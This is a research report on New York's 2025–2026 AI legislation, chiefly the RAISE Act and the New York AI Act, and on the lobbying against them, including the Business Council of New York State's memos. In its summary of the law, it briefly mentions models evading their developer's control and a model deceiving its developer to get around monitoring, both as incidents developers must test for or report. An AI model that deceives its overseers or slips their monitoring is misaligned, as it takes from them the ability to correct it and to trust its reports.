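# The Business Council of New York State and the 2025 industry opposition to New York's AI bills

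## What were the New York AI bills of 2025, and what became of them?

The Business Council of New York State (the Council) is a statewide employers' group in Albany that lobbies the governor and legislature for businesses of all kinds. In 2025 the legislature considered two bills on artificial intelligence. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set safety rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The New York AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Both houses passed the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. The New York AI Act passed the Senate but not the Assembly.

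Technology trade groups, investors and local business groups opposed these two bills, which cover very different companies. The RAISE Act applies to a handful of AI developers, while the New York AI Act would have applied to any private employer that used software to screen job applicants, including many of the kinds of employers the Council represents.

### The RAISE Act as passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who was soon running for Congress, sponsored the RAISE Act, and both houses passed it on June 12, 2025. The bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to "frontier models". A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations (single steps of arithmetic) and the computing for its final training run cost more than $100 million at published US cloud prices. The definition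 also covered smaller models that a developer had trained from a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

The duties, however, applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A startup that distilled a model for $6 million would have built a frontier model under the act but would have had no duties. The blog post *RTFB the RAISE Act* replied to critics who invoked 9,000 startups that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything.

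Most of the act depended on the concept of "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model had caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. When another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it.

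Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe protections against critical harm and defenses against theft and misuse of the model. It also had to describe in detail the tests for whether the model could evade its developer's control or help someone do great damage. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, show state officials a nearly complete one on request, and review the protocol every year. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

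Developers had 72 hours to report any "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, starting when they learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe one had happened. An incident that hurt nobody still counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Such an incident could be the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting without a user's request.

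The strongest clause barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act did not define "unreasonable", so the developer would judge that first and a court would have the final say. The attorney general could seek an injunction, along with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Private citizens got no right to sue. These provisions were to take effect 90 days after the bill became law.

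### Hochul's rewrite

New York's legislature passes many of its bills in a rush before its session ends in June and sends them to the governor in batches over the rest of the year. The RAISE Act reached Hochul only in December. She then had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on "chapter amendments" with its sponsors, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes chapter amendments as an agreement to sign a bill only if lawmakers promptly revise it as the governor asks. In practice, the governor signs the text that passed, and the legislature enacts a second bill in the new year to change it. The threat of a veto gives her leverage in these negotiations, and lobbyists on every side can focus on her during the months before she acts.

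In her opening offer, Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with text almost identical to SB 53, the frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed on September 29, 2025. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law that requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, and it gives whistleblowers some protection. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had been urging her toward it. Her draft dropped the RAISE Act's ban on risky releases and the terms that would have covered future models from foreign developers such as China's DeepSeek.

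Accounts differ on how Hochul's draft handled incident reports. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the draft dropped the reporting requirement entirely. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed a 15-day deadline that applied only once an incident had definitely occurred. Route Fifty's account is more likely, since SB 53 contains a 15-day rule and Hochul was copying SB 53 nearly word for word.

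At first, Hochul treated her proposal as her best offer, and legislators could not accept such large concessions. The two sides eventually settled on the California text with a few additions. The table compares the bill that passed, Hochul's first offer, and the final law.

| | Passed in June 2025 and signed December 19 | Hochul's December proposal, modeled on SB 53 | Chapter amendment, signed March 27, 2026 |
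|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers above a revenue threshold | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
| **Risky releases** | Ban where the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| **Safety plan** | In place, and public with redactions, before release | Public account of how the developer "approaches" risks | Public account, "in detail", of how the developer "handles" risks |
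| **Incident reports** | 72 hours, including on reasonable belief | 15 days, confirmed incidents only | 72 hours, including on reasonable belief |
| **Top fines** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, California's cap | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul signed the June text of the RAISE Act on December 19. In her approval message, she objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to change it. Much of the coverage that winter therefore described terms that were not yet law. Schwartz (2026), in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, noted that the enacted text still lacked the agreed revisions as of January 5, and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned that the statute still used the old computing-cost thresholds.

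Lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment, S.8828, on January 6, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the Assembly passed it on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27 as chapter 96 of that year's laws. The amendment moved the act's start date to January 1, 2027. By a count of days, the original act's 90-day clock had run out on March 19, so the stricter law was technically in force for about a week.

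The sponsors still claimed victory. Gounardes told reporters that New York now had "the strongest law in the country", and Bores argued that the deal proved SB 53 was a first step, not a ceiling. Berman and Oberfield, lawyers in private practice, thought the law went no further than California's in substance. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a law that closely tracks SB 53 but departs from it in a few important ways. That seems about right. The structure is California's, but legislators won back faster reporting, somewhat higher fines for repeat violations and a New York regulator.

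That regulator is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that oversees banks and insurers. The amendment, in the version the New York State Senate publishes, lets the office write rules and makes the large developers pay its costs. These developers must register with the office and, every three months, send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Companies that train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold but earn less than $500 million have lighter duties and are not subject to the attorney general's fines. They must publish a basic report with each new model and report critical incidents.

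The threshold for mass harm fell from 100 people to more than 50, which makes the law slightly broader. The definition of a reportable incident became much narrower. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model now count only if they result in death or bodily injury. An incident still counts without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that developers also no longer have to publish their safety plans before they release a model.

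As of early December 2026, the law is weeks from taking effect. The new office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Large developers must register by January 1. The federal government remains a threat to the law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Spangler quotes a White House official still objecting to a "patchwork" of state rules in September 2026.

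### The New York AI Act

The New York AI Act (S.1169 in the Senate, A.8884 in the Assembly) covers AI systems used in "consequential decisions" about hiring, firing, pay and promotion, school admissions, housing, health care, insurance, lending and legal services. New York gives a bill a new letter each time its sponsor amends it. Print B, on the New York State Senate's site, would place duties on the developer that builds an AI system for such decisions and on the deployer that uses one, such as a supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with a vendor's software.

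The basic duty on both is to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination by the system. Deployers would have a good deal more to do:

- tell people at the outset that an AI system will make or help make the decision, and tell them again within ten days that it has done so;
- offer an appeal with human review, and normally answer it within 45 days;
- have a trained person with authority to change the outcome review every consequential decision, whether or not anyone appeals;
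- run a written risk management program, and file regular reports with the Department of Financial Services.

Developers and deployers would also need independent audits. Developers would need one within six months of offering a system and every year after that. Deployers would need one within six months of starting to use a system, another a year later, and one every two years after that. The auditor could not have done any other work for the company in the previous twelve months. A company could use one of its own employees as the auditor only if an outside audit would cost more than 1% of the business's total value.

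Print B exempts state and local government and the public universities, and it excludes everyday software such as spreadsheets and spam filters, but it has no exemption for small businesses as such. Fines are up to $25,000 per violation for developers and $10,000 for deployers. These are far below those in the RAISE Act, but an employer could be fined without ever having trained a model.

Print B lets the attorney general sue. It creates no general private right of action, but it adds the basic anti-discrimination duty to the state's Human Rights Law, which already lets people who suffer discrimination go to court. A rejected applicant could therefore sue over a biased hiring tool, though probably not over a late audit. In the attorney general's cases, when a company asks the court to dismiss, the judge must presume that the AI system broke the law and caused the alleged harm. The company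 needs "clear and convincing evidence" to overcome that presumption, and an audit alone would not be enough.

The Senate passed the New York AI Act in June 2025, but the Assembly did not. There is no sign that the Assembly took it up in 2026 either, though other technology bills advanced that year. O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) lists a ban on retailers using personal data to set individual prices, which passed the Senate by 39 votes to 21 and the Assembly by 100 to 42. When State Senator Kristen Gonzalez argued for further rules that October in *New York still needs more AI regulation* (2026), the AI measures awaiting Hochul's signature concerned chatbots and data centers. Unpassed bills lapse when the two-year session ends with 2026, so the Act's supporters would have to reintroduce it in January.

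In the same months, industry groups also fought a non-AI bill, the New York Health Information Privacy Act (NY HIPA), which would have restricted what companies do with people's health data. Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill* describes the veto as a welcome result for the organizations that had called the bill unworkable.

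## Who else opposed the bills, and what did they argue?

National technology trade associations, venture capital investors and an investor-backed advocacy group led the opposition to the RAISE Act. They wrote to legislative leaders in May and early June 2025, while lawmakers were still amending the bill, and turned to Hochul after it passed. Several New York business figures supported them in newspaper columns. However, of the 79 letters to legislators that San Francisco Public Press counted, 73 favored the bill.

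### The letters and their senders

The first joint letter went to the party leaders of both houses on May 12. R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists nine signatories:

- five technology trade associations: Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA);
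- Engine, which lobbies for startups;
- the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, two think tanks that favor light regulation of technology;
- Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who signed in a personal capacity.

Neither the Council nor Tech:NYC, the trade group for New York City's technology companies, signed the letter. However, a footnote credits Tech:NYC for the letter's figure of more than 2,000 AI startups in New York.

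Thirty investors and one firm, DCG, sent a separate letter on May 29. Empire Report published it in *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). Ten of the investors were from Union Square Ventures, a New York firm. Others included the Silicon Valley investor Ron Conway and two co-founders of the eyewear company Warby Parker. The signers praised the bill's aim but asked legislators to reconsider its audits and liability rules, a milder position than the outright opposition in the May 12 letter.

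Two more groups wrote just before the vote. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry body with over 1,200 member companies, sent out its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) on June 9. The AI Alliance (2025), which promotes open-source AI (models that anyone can download and build on), wrote to the leaders of both houses the next day. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) lists Meta, IBM, Intel, New York University and Cornell among the Alliance's members.

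The bill passed on June 12. On June 17, Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, asked Governor Hochul on NetChoice's behalf to reject it, and CCIA (2025) called for a veto the same day. Chamber of Progress also wrote to her, complaining that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" (quoted in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). In a June 18 statement, Tech:NYC (2025) called the bill well-intentioned but harmful to New York's position in AI, though it did not ask for a veto.

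### The advertising campaigns

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, ran the most visible campaign. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that the network sent legislators a single memo opposing the RAISE Act, the New York AI Act and a third bill on disclosing the data used to train AI models. The network planned to spend at least six figures.

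Transformer found that by early October the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. One, with the firm J Strategies, covered online petitions, community outreach and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". By then, the network's Google ads against the RAISE Act had cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times, and its Facebook ads had cost between $57,000 and $70,000 and appeared about 2 million times. Some of the Facebook ads supplied a form letter to send to the governor. The network's website, *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, urged a veto, and its petition page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, collected supporters' details.

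The AI Alliance also bought ads, starting on November 23, titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field put their cost at $17,000 to $25,000 and their possible audience at more than two million people. None of the member universities she contacted commented on whether they knew about the ads.

These are modest sums for a campaign in one of the largest US states, but Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since his social media bill two years earlier. Bores complained that some of the loudest opponents had never engaged with the text. He had given the affected AI companies an early draft about a year before and a second one in December 2024. He said that some sent substantive replies, but that venture capital groups in California declined to propose edits and later paid to kill the bill.

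### Six arguments

The opponents made many of the same arguments. The table shows which of six arguments each group made against the RAISE Act in 2025, before Hochul proposed her rewrite.

| | Patchwork of state laws | Liability for other people's misuse | Vague terms | Harm to startups | Harm to open models | Companies leaving or withholding products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute and eight others, May 12 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
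| Investors' letter in Empire Report, May 29 | – | Liability in general | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer Technology Association, June 9 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| AI Alliance, June 10 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hedger for NetChoice, June 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| CCIA, June 17 | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tech:NYC, June 18 | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| American Innovators Network, memo and web pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

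Before the vote, opponents also commonly objected to annual independent audits. The investors and the Consumer Technology Association argued that there were too few qualified auditors. The investors added that mandatory audits would let an unproven industry dictate product development. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Bores says the audit requirement was dropped during negotiations because the industry refused to accept it. The May 12 signatories had also objected to fines based on a developer's computing costs and headcount, but the June text set fixed maximum fines. These objections in the early letters therefore don't apply to the bill Hochul received.

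In *BSA Voices Strong Concerns on New York AI Act* (2025), the Business Software Alliance (BSA) objected to the bill's audits, to private lawsuits and to rules that it said would make companies answer for what others did. The industry was right that this bill required audits. They remained in Print B, which also leaves room for some private suits. BSA also called the Senate's process rushed. Senator Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, told City & State that she had yet to see an AI bill the industry was "truly willing to support in a substantive way".

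### Did the RAISE Act cover startups?

Almost every opponent raised concerns about startups, though the act's text gave little basis for them. The American Innovators Network acknowledged the $100 million threshold but argued that "every startup will eventually be covered", because the total builds up over a company's life and includes all its research. Spending does accumulate, but only the cost of computing used to train frontier models counted toward the threshold. A startup that distilled models for $6 million each would have had no duties under the act until it had made 17 of them.

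The network also warned that more efficient training would bring smaller developers under the act. That seems backwards, since a company that trains more cheaply stays further below a spending threshold. The AI Alliance had the opposite worry, that a rule based on computing power would miss some of the risk because small models were already rivaling large ones. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, but it is in tension with the claim that the act covered too many companies.

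Few companies of any size would have qualified in mid-2025. According to *RTFB the RAISE Act*, xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model above 10²⁶ operations. Opponents also gave different figures for the number of startups in danger. The May 12 letter cited more than 2,000 AI startups in New York, while Chamber of Progress cited 9,000. The Business Council of Westchester, a county business group separate from the Council, cited over 9,000 startups but counted only 450 of them as dedicated AI companies.

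The argument is stronger for startups that build on other companies' open models. The AI Alliance, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association all feared that large developers would stop releasing such models or would forbid New Yorkers to use them. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot monitor how people use them or take them back, so it would have had fewer ways than a company with a closed model to show that it had reduced the risk of critical harm. The Alliance's prediction of a "de facto ban" on large open models goes beyond the bill's text, which barred only releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

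### Other people's misuse, and vague terms

Hedger compared AI developers with carmakers, who are not held liable when a driver speeds, and the May 12 signatories used much the same comparison. But US law does hold carmakers liable for defective designs, and the passed act similarly made developers liable only for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented. They would not have been liable for Hedger's "unforeseen, creative misuses." The May signatories had a stronger argument, because the original March print, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), had a looser test. Gounardes used cars to argue the other side, asking in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) whether parents would let a child ride in one with no seatbelt or airbags.

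CCIA warned that developers of open models would face lawsuits for harm they neither caused nor intended. Only the attorney general could sue under the act.

The complaint about vague terms was stronger. The act required developers to "appropriately reduce" risks and to avoid "unreasonable" ones, but defined neither word. Hochul made a similar criticism when she signed it. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable", an issue in many laws. Such general standards let companies choose their own safety methods, but a developer facing a $10 million fine could understandably want more guidance.

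BSA's objection that the incident reports were "unworkable" is less convincing. *RTFB the RAISE Act* points out that a report needed only a date, the reason the event qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what had happened. Deciding which events qualified would have been harder.

In August the sponsors responded to the claim that developers could not comply. In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes (2025) and Bores pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had just signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. They argued that this showed the RAISE Act was feasible too. The signings are good evidence that large companies can write and follow safety plans, but weaker evidence that they could comply with the ban on risky releases, whose meaning depended on how a New York court would read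 one word.

### Patchwork and exodus

NetChoice and the American Innovators Network wanted Congress to set the rules, because AI services cross state lines. No state had a frontier AI law in June 2025, so they were warning about possible future conflicts between state laws. The sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better but did not expect one, and Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists".

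California signed SB 53 in September, which meant New York's bill could conflict with another state's law. Hochul's rewrite removed most of that conflict. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, conclude that developers do not yet face the substantial extra burden that advocates of federal preemption had predicted. New York may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard as compliance with its own. Their conclusion covers only frontier AI laws, and state laws on discrimination or child safety could still diverge.

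The investors and CCIA predicted that companies or projects would leave New York. The May 12 signatories undercut this argument when they complained that the act would reach developers anywhere in the country. If so, a developer could not escape the act by moving to another state, only by withholding its models from New Yorkers. That is a more serious possibility. *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025) noted that companies had largely done this in Europe in response to tough regulation. Bores answered that New York has the third-largest economy of any state and that companies had no economic reason to pull out, though he allowed that they might do so out of "political pettiness".

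### Arguments particular to one group

Only NetChoice raised the First Amendment. Hedger argued that making a company describe how it would reduce critical harm forces it to speak about its product's dangers. He cited a 2024 ruling that NetChoice had won against California in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose rulings do not bind judges in New York. The objection still applies to the rewritten law, which requires developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk.

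BSA objected to publication for a different reason, calling a published safety protocol "a roadmap for bad actors". The act let developers redact the public copy, which addresses much of this objection.

The May 12 signatories also objected to the exemption for Empire AI, the state's university computing project. They asked why any models should be exempt if models were inherently dangerous. In amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law* that fall, Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, argued that the academic exemption was too unclear to protect Empire AI and similar partnerships with industry.

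### The local columns

Miller's was one of at least four columns by New Yorkers against the act. In *As Westchester Embraces AI, RAISE Act Threatens to Hold Us Back*, John Ravitz, who runs the Business Council of Westchester, asked Hochul to reject the act. His phrase "ill-defined misuses, creating a climate of legal uncertainty" closely matches "ill-defined misuses" and "a climate of extreme legal uncertainty" in Hedger's letter for NetChoice. In *New York needs balance in AI*, Marc Alessi, head of the Business Incubator Association of New York State, repeated the May 12 letter's figures of 2,000 AI startups, 35 large ones and $17 billion raised. The two men probably worked from talking points already in circulation, but the similarities don't show who supplied them.

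The columns were also less accurate than the trade groups' letters. Alessi warned of new costs for small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI, but the RAISE Act put no duties on deployers. He may have been thinking of the New York AI Act. Miller described models waiting for "government approval", which the act did not require. Writing as president of the Long Island African American Chamber of Commerce, Andrews claimed in *Misguided RAISE Act could undermine LI entrepreneurs* that the act would hold developers liable for models others had created, but it imposed duties on large developers for their own models. He was more accurate in saying that small firms relied on open models.

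### What the AI companies did

The leading AI companies mostly avoided public opposition. The day after the bill passed, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the company had no official position, but he thought the bill was too broad and might pose a risk to "smaller companies". Gounardes told Zeff that this "misses the mark". In July, Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

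OpenAI, Google and Meta did not answer Zeff's request for comment in June. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act. Lobbying records do not show what the two companies asked for in private. Both companies belong to and help fund NetChoice and CCIA, which opposed the RAISE Act. Meta also belongs to and helps fund the AI Alliance, which opposed it too.

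By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had come to support the law. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that both expressed support when Hochul signed it and also called for federal legislation. The deal they praised was based on SB 53, which California had already enacted and which would bind them whatever New York did.

### The split over the signed law

The opponents had begun to diverge before the signing. In November NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were still pressing Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025), while Tech:NYC wanted it to look more like California's law. On December 19 Tech:NYC welcomed the result as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* thanked Hochul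 for her amendments but said that the law still added to a growing patchwork.

Many of the opponents' objections prevailed. NetChoice had attacked the term "unreasonable risk", and the ban that relied on it was removed. The Consumer Technology Association and BSA had criticized the rules on incidents, and the amendment narrowed them. The American Innovators Network had objected to covering distilled models, and that provision was also removed. Other efforts failed. Hochul did not veto the bill, and developers must still publish their safety plans. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), strong efforts to extend the reporting deadline to as many as 15 days were also unsuccessful.

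Lobbying may not have caused the results to match the demands, since Hochul used SB 53 as her base text and it already lacked most of these provisions. But lobbying may have affected her choice of SB 53. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the final negotiations, and that Hochul's office would not give up the California approach. Hochul never publicly explained the choice, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably saw the California framework as less vulnerable to an industry backlash.

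Both sides also raised money for Hochul. Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that Conway and Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her, and judged that she had sided with the tech interests. Bores had co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. By their account, Hochul ignored those preferences in her first draft and went further than the group had asked.

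## What did the Business Council itself say and do?

The Council appears to have taken no public position on the RAISE Act or the New York AI Act in 2025. It worked on other bills that year, including NY HIPA. It publicly opposed the New York AI Act in April 2026, ten months after the Senate passed it.

### Members and money

*The VOICE for New York State Business*, the Business Council of New York State's 2025–2026 report, counts more than 3,300 members, including companies, local chambers of commerce and trade associations. Small businesses make up 76% of the membership, but they may not supply most of the money, because annual dues range from $385 to $100,000.

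Executive Vice President Paul Zuber leads a government affairs team of six lobbyists and a legislative assistant. The Council also has a political action committee, which, unlike a super PAC, gives money directly to candidates. Most of its funds come from members' dues, up to $99 from each eligible member.

The Council does not say in the report whether any large AI developer is a member. The board has ten officers and 57 directors besides the president, but the report names only the chair, Richard Constable of Madison Square Garden Entertainment. Among technology companies, IBM has the clearest historical tie. According to the Business Council of New York State's *About The Business Council*, IBM's chief executive was the Council's first chair, and another IBM executive, Linda Sanford, later served as co-chair. An undated list in LittleSis' *David W Anderson* includes executives from Microsoft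 and AT&T, but it still has Sanford as vice chair, and the board has had many chairs since then. This evidence does not show that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta is a member, but only a full membership list could rule them out.

### The 2025 record

Web searches, including of the Council's own indexed pages, found no 2025 memo, letter or press quotation from the Council on either bill. The searches did not cover the state's lobbying disclosures or Governor Hochul's file on the RAISE Act, so the Council may have lobbied privately on the act or written to her about it.

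The Business Council of Westchester, whose chief executive asked Hochul to reject the RAISE Act, is a different organization from the Business Council of New York State. A July 2025 request to veto a bill on disclosing who owns limited liability companies lists the two as separate signatories (Business Council of Westchester, 2025).

The Council's priorities for the year were mostly outside technology. The Business Council of New York State's *2025 Legislative Agenda* (2025) covers subjects from unemployment insurance to wine in grocery stores and has no item on AI regulation. In it, the Council opposes a tougher antitrust standard for dominant companies and supports rules to allow driverless cars, with the note "Waymo is pushing". (Google's parent, Alphabet, owns Waymo, a driverless car company.) The agenda dates from January, two months before the first print of the RAISE Act, so the act's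 absence from it means little.

Looking back on 2025, the Council took credit for more than a dozen vetoes and named three of the larger ones. Those three bills would have expanded wrongful death suits, required more disclosure of company ownership, and let people sue businesses in New York over events elsewhere. None concerned AI. But this list is weak evidence too, because the RAISE Act could not have appeared on it after Hochul signed it, and the Council left out the veto of NY HIPA, which it had publicly demanded.

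### The campaign against NY HIPA

The Council joined technology groups in opposing the health privacy bill. CCIA's *Request for Veto of S.929/A.2141 (NY Health Information Privacy Act)* (2025), a joint letter sent to Hochul on December 1, listed 46 signatories, with Tech:NYC first and the Council second. Four of the five trade associations that had signed the May 12 letter against the RAISE Act also signed this one: Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association. Most of the other signatories, such as groups representing bankers, insurers and grocers, and local chambers of commerce, had taken no part in the RAISE Act fight.

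The signatories argued that the bill defined health information so broadly that it could cover purchases of shampoo or toilet paper. They also objected that service providers would need consent from consumers they never dealt with. Because the bill had no exemption for staff benefits, they feared that it would reach employers' everyday personnel work, such as disability leave and wellness programs.

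Heather Mulligan, the Council's president, made the case again on December 17 in *Reject N.Y. Health Information Privacy Act* (Mulligan, 2025), a column marked as sponsored content. She warned of "an unnecessary patchwork of laws across the nation" and recommended Colorado's privacy law as a workable model. The column came with a copy of the letter with four more signatories, including the YMCA of Greater New York. Mulligan did not mention the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed two days later.

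### The project with Bores

Bloomberg Government's *NY Business Group Pushing AI Effort To Scrub Old Regulatory Laws* (2025) reported that the Council was backing Bores's plan to repeal outdated laws that AI had identified. Mulligan called the plan a first step to "get rid of the junk". The Council was working with Bores on this bill while technology groups were pressing Hochul to reject his AI safety bill.

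Bores and former Stanford researchers had run all of New York's laws through an AI tool called MESA. They asked the same four questions about every provision, including whether it was obsolete and whether anyone could sensibly enforce it. The newspaper commentary *Steamboats and telegraphs?* gives results including a law that required many international money transfers to travel by steamboat and another that required many elevators to have chairs.

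Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *An Act to repeal certain provisions of the general business law* (2025) on December 19, the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act. State Senator Fahy sponsored a Senate version of the same title. The Council wants the state to go further and use Empire AI, the university computing project, to look for duplication and contradictions in state laws and regulations.

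The project shows that the Council and the RAISE Act's sponsor, Bores, were on good working terms, but not that the Council supported the act. Five months later, the Council still opposed another of his AI bills.

### The memo on the New York AI Act

In January 2026, senators held a hearing on the New York AI Act to collect responses that might help them adjust the bill, according to the New York State Senate (2026). The Business Council of New York State announced its opposition on April 20. In its memo, *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* (2026), the Council argued that discrimination law already covers AI and that the attorney general's office had said so at the hearing.

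The Council objected mainly to private lawsuits and to the presumption that the company is at fault, which it called "guilty until proven innocent". It warned that small businesses would settle weak cases because they could not afford a trial. Its example was a Long Island Dairy Queen whose owners paid $450,000 to settle a suit over how often they paid their staff. Lawyers and fees took $305,000 of that, and the former workers who had been paid every two weeks got less than $200 each. The case shows how badly private enforcement can work, but it arose under a wage law and did not involve AI or a presumption of fault.

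The second complaint was the cost of audits. A representative of Schellman, an accounting firm, had told the hearing that a first audit would cost $20,000 to $50,000 and later ones would cost closer to $20,000. A deployer would need two audits in roughly its first 18 months, which might cost $40,000 to $70,000 in total, a serious expense for a small business. Print B's exception for costly outside audits offers some relief. If an audit cost $30,000, any business worth less than $3 million could have its own employee do it instead.

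The Council also claimed that no qualified auditors existed, although the same memo quoted an audit firm's prices. Its claim that there were no agreed standards for such audits was stronger. Without them, a company could pay for an audit and still not know whether it had complied.

The memo addressed Print A. Print B largely resolves the Council's complaints about private lawsuits and the coverage of everyday software, but keeps the presumption of fault in cases the attorney general brings.

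### Four other AI memos

Eight days later the Council opposed a bill that would make companies liable when their chatbots give advice that only a licensed professional may give. *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) is the most constructive of the Council's AI memos. The Council pointed out that the bill could apply to a doctor who used AI to draft clinical notes and to a chatbot that had never claimed to be a doctor. It proposed four amendments, which would limit the bill to real impersonation and protect operators that clearly disclose that their product is an AI.

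The Business Council of New York State opposed a bill by Gonzalez and Bores on chatbot features that are unsafe for minors. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), dated May 9, the Council argued that no amendment could fix the bill without serious damage to the state's innovation economy. The bill would restrict chatbots from calling themselves "I", offering personal opinions or remembering users for more than 12 hours. The Council noted that a shopping assistant that said "I found three options for you" would be using an unsafe feature. It also objected that the bill had no exemption for educational tools, and that checking users' ages would mean collecting personal data from adults as well.

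The other two memos are undated. In *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, the Council opposed requiring generative AI systems to carry a notice that their output may be inaccurate. It wanted the bill to exempt tools that businesses use internally, and it objected to a penalty of $1,000 per user that would apply even if no one was harmed. Legislators introduced the bill early in the 2025–2026 session, so the Council may have written the memo in either year. If it did so in 2025, it publicly opposed at least one AI bill while saying nothing about the two larger ones.

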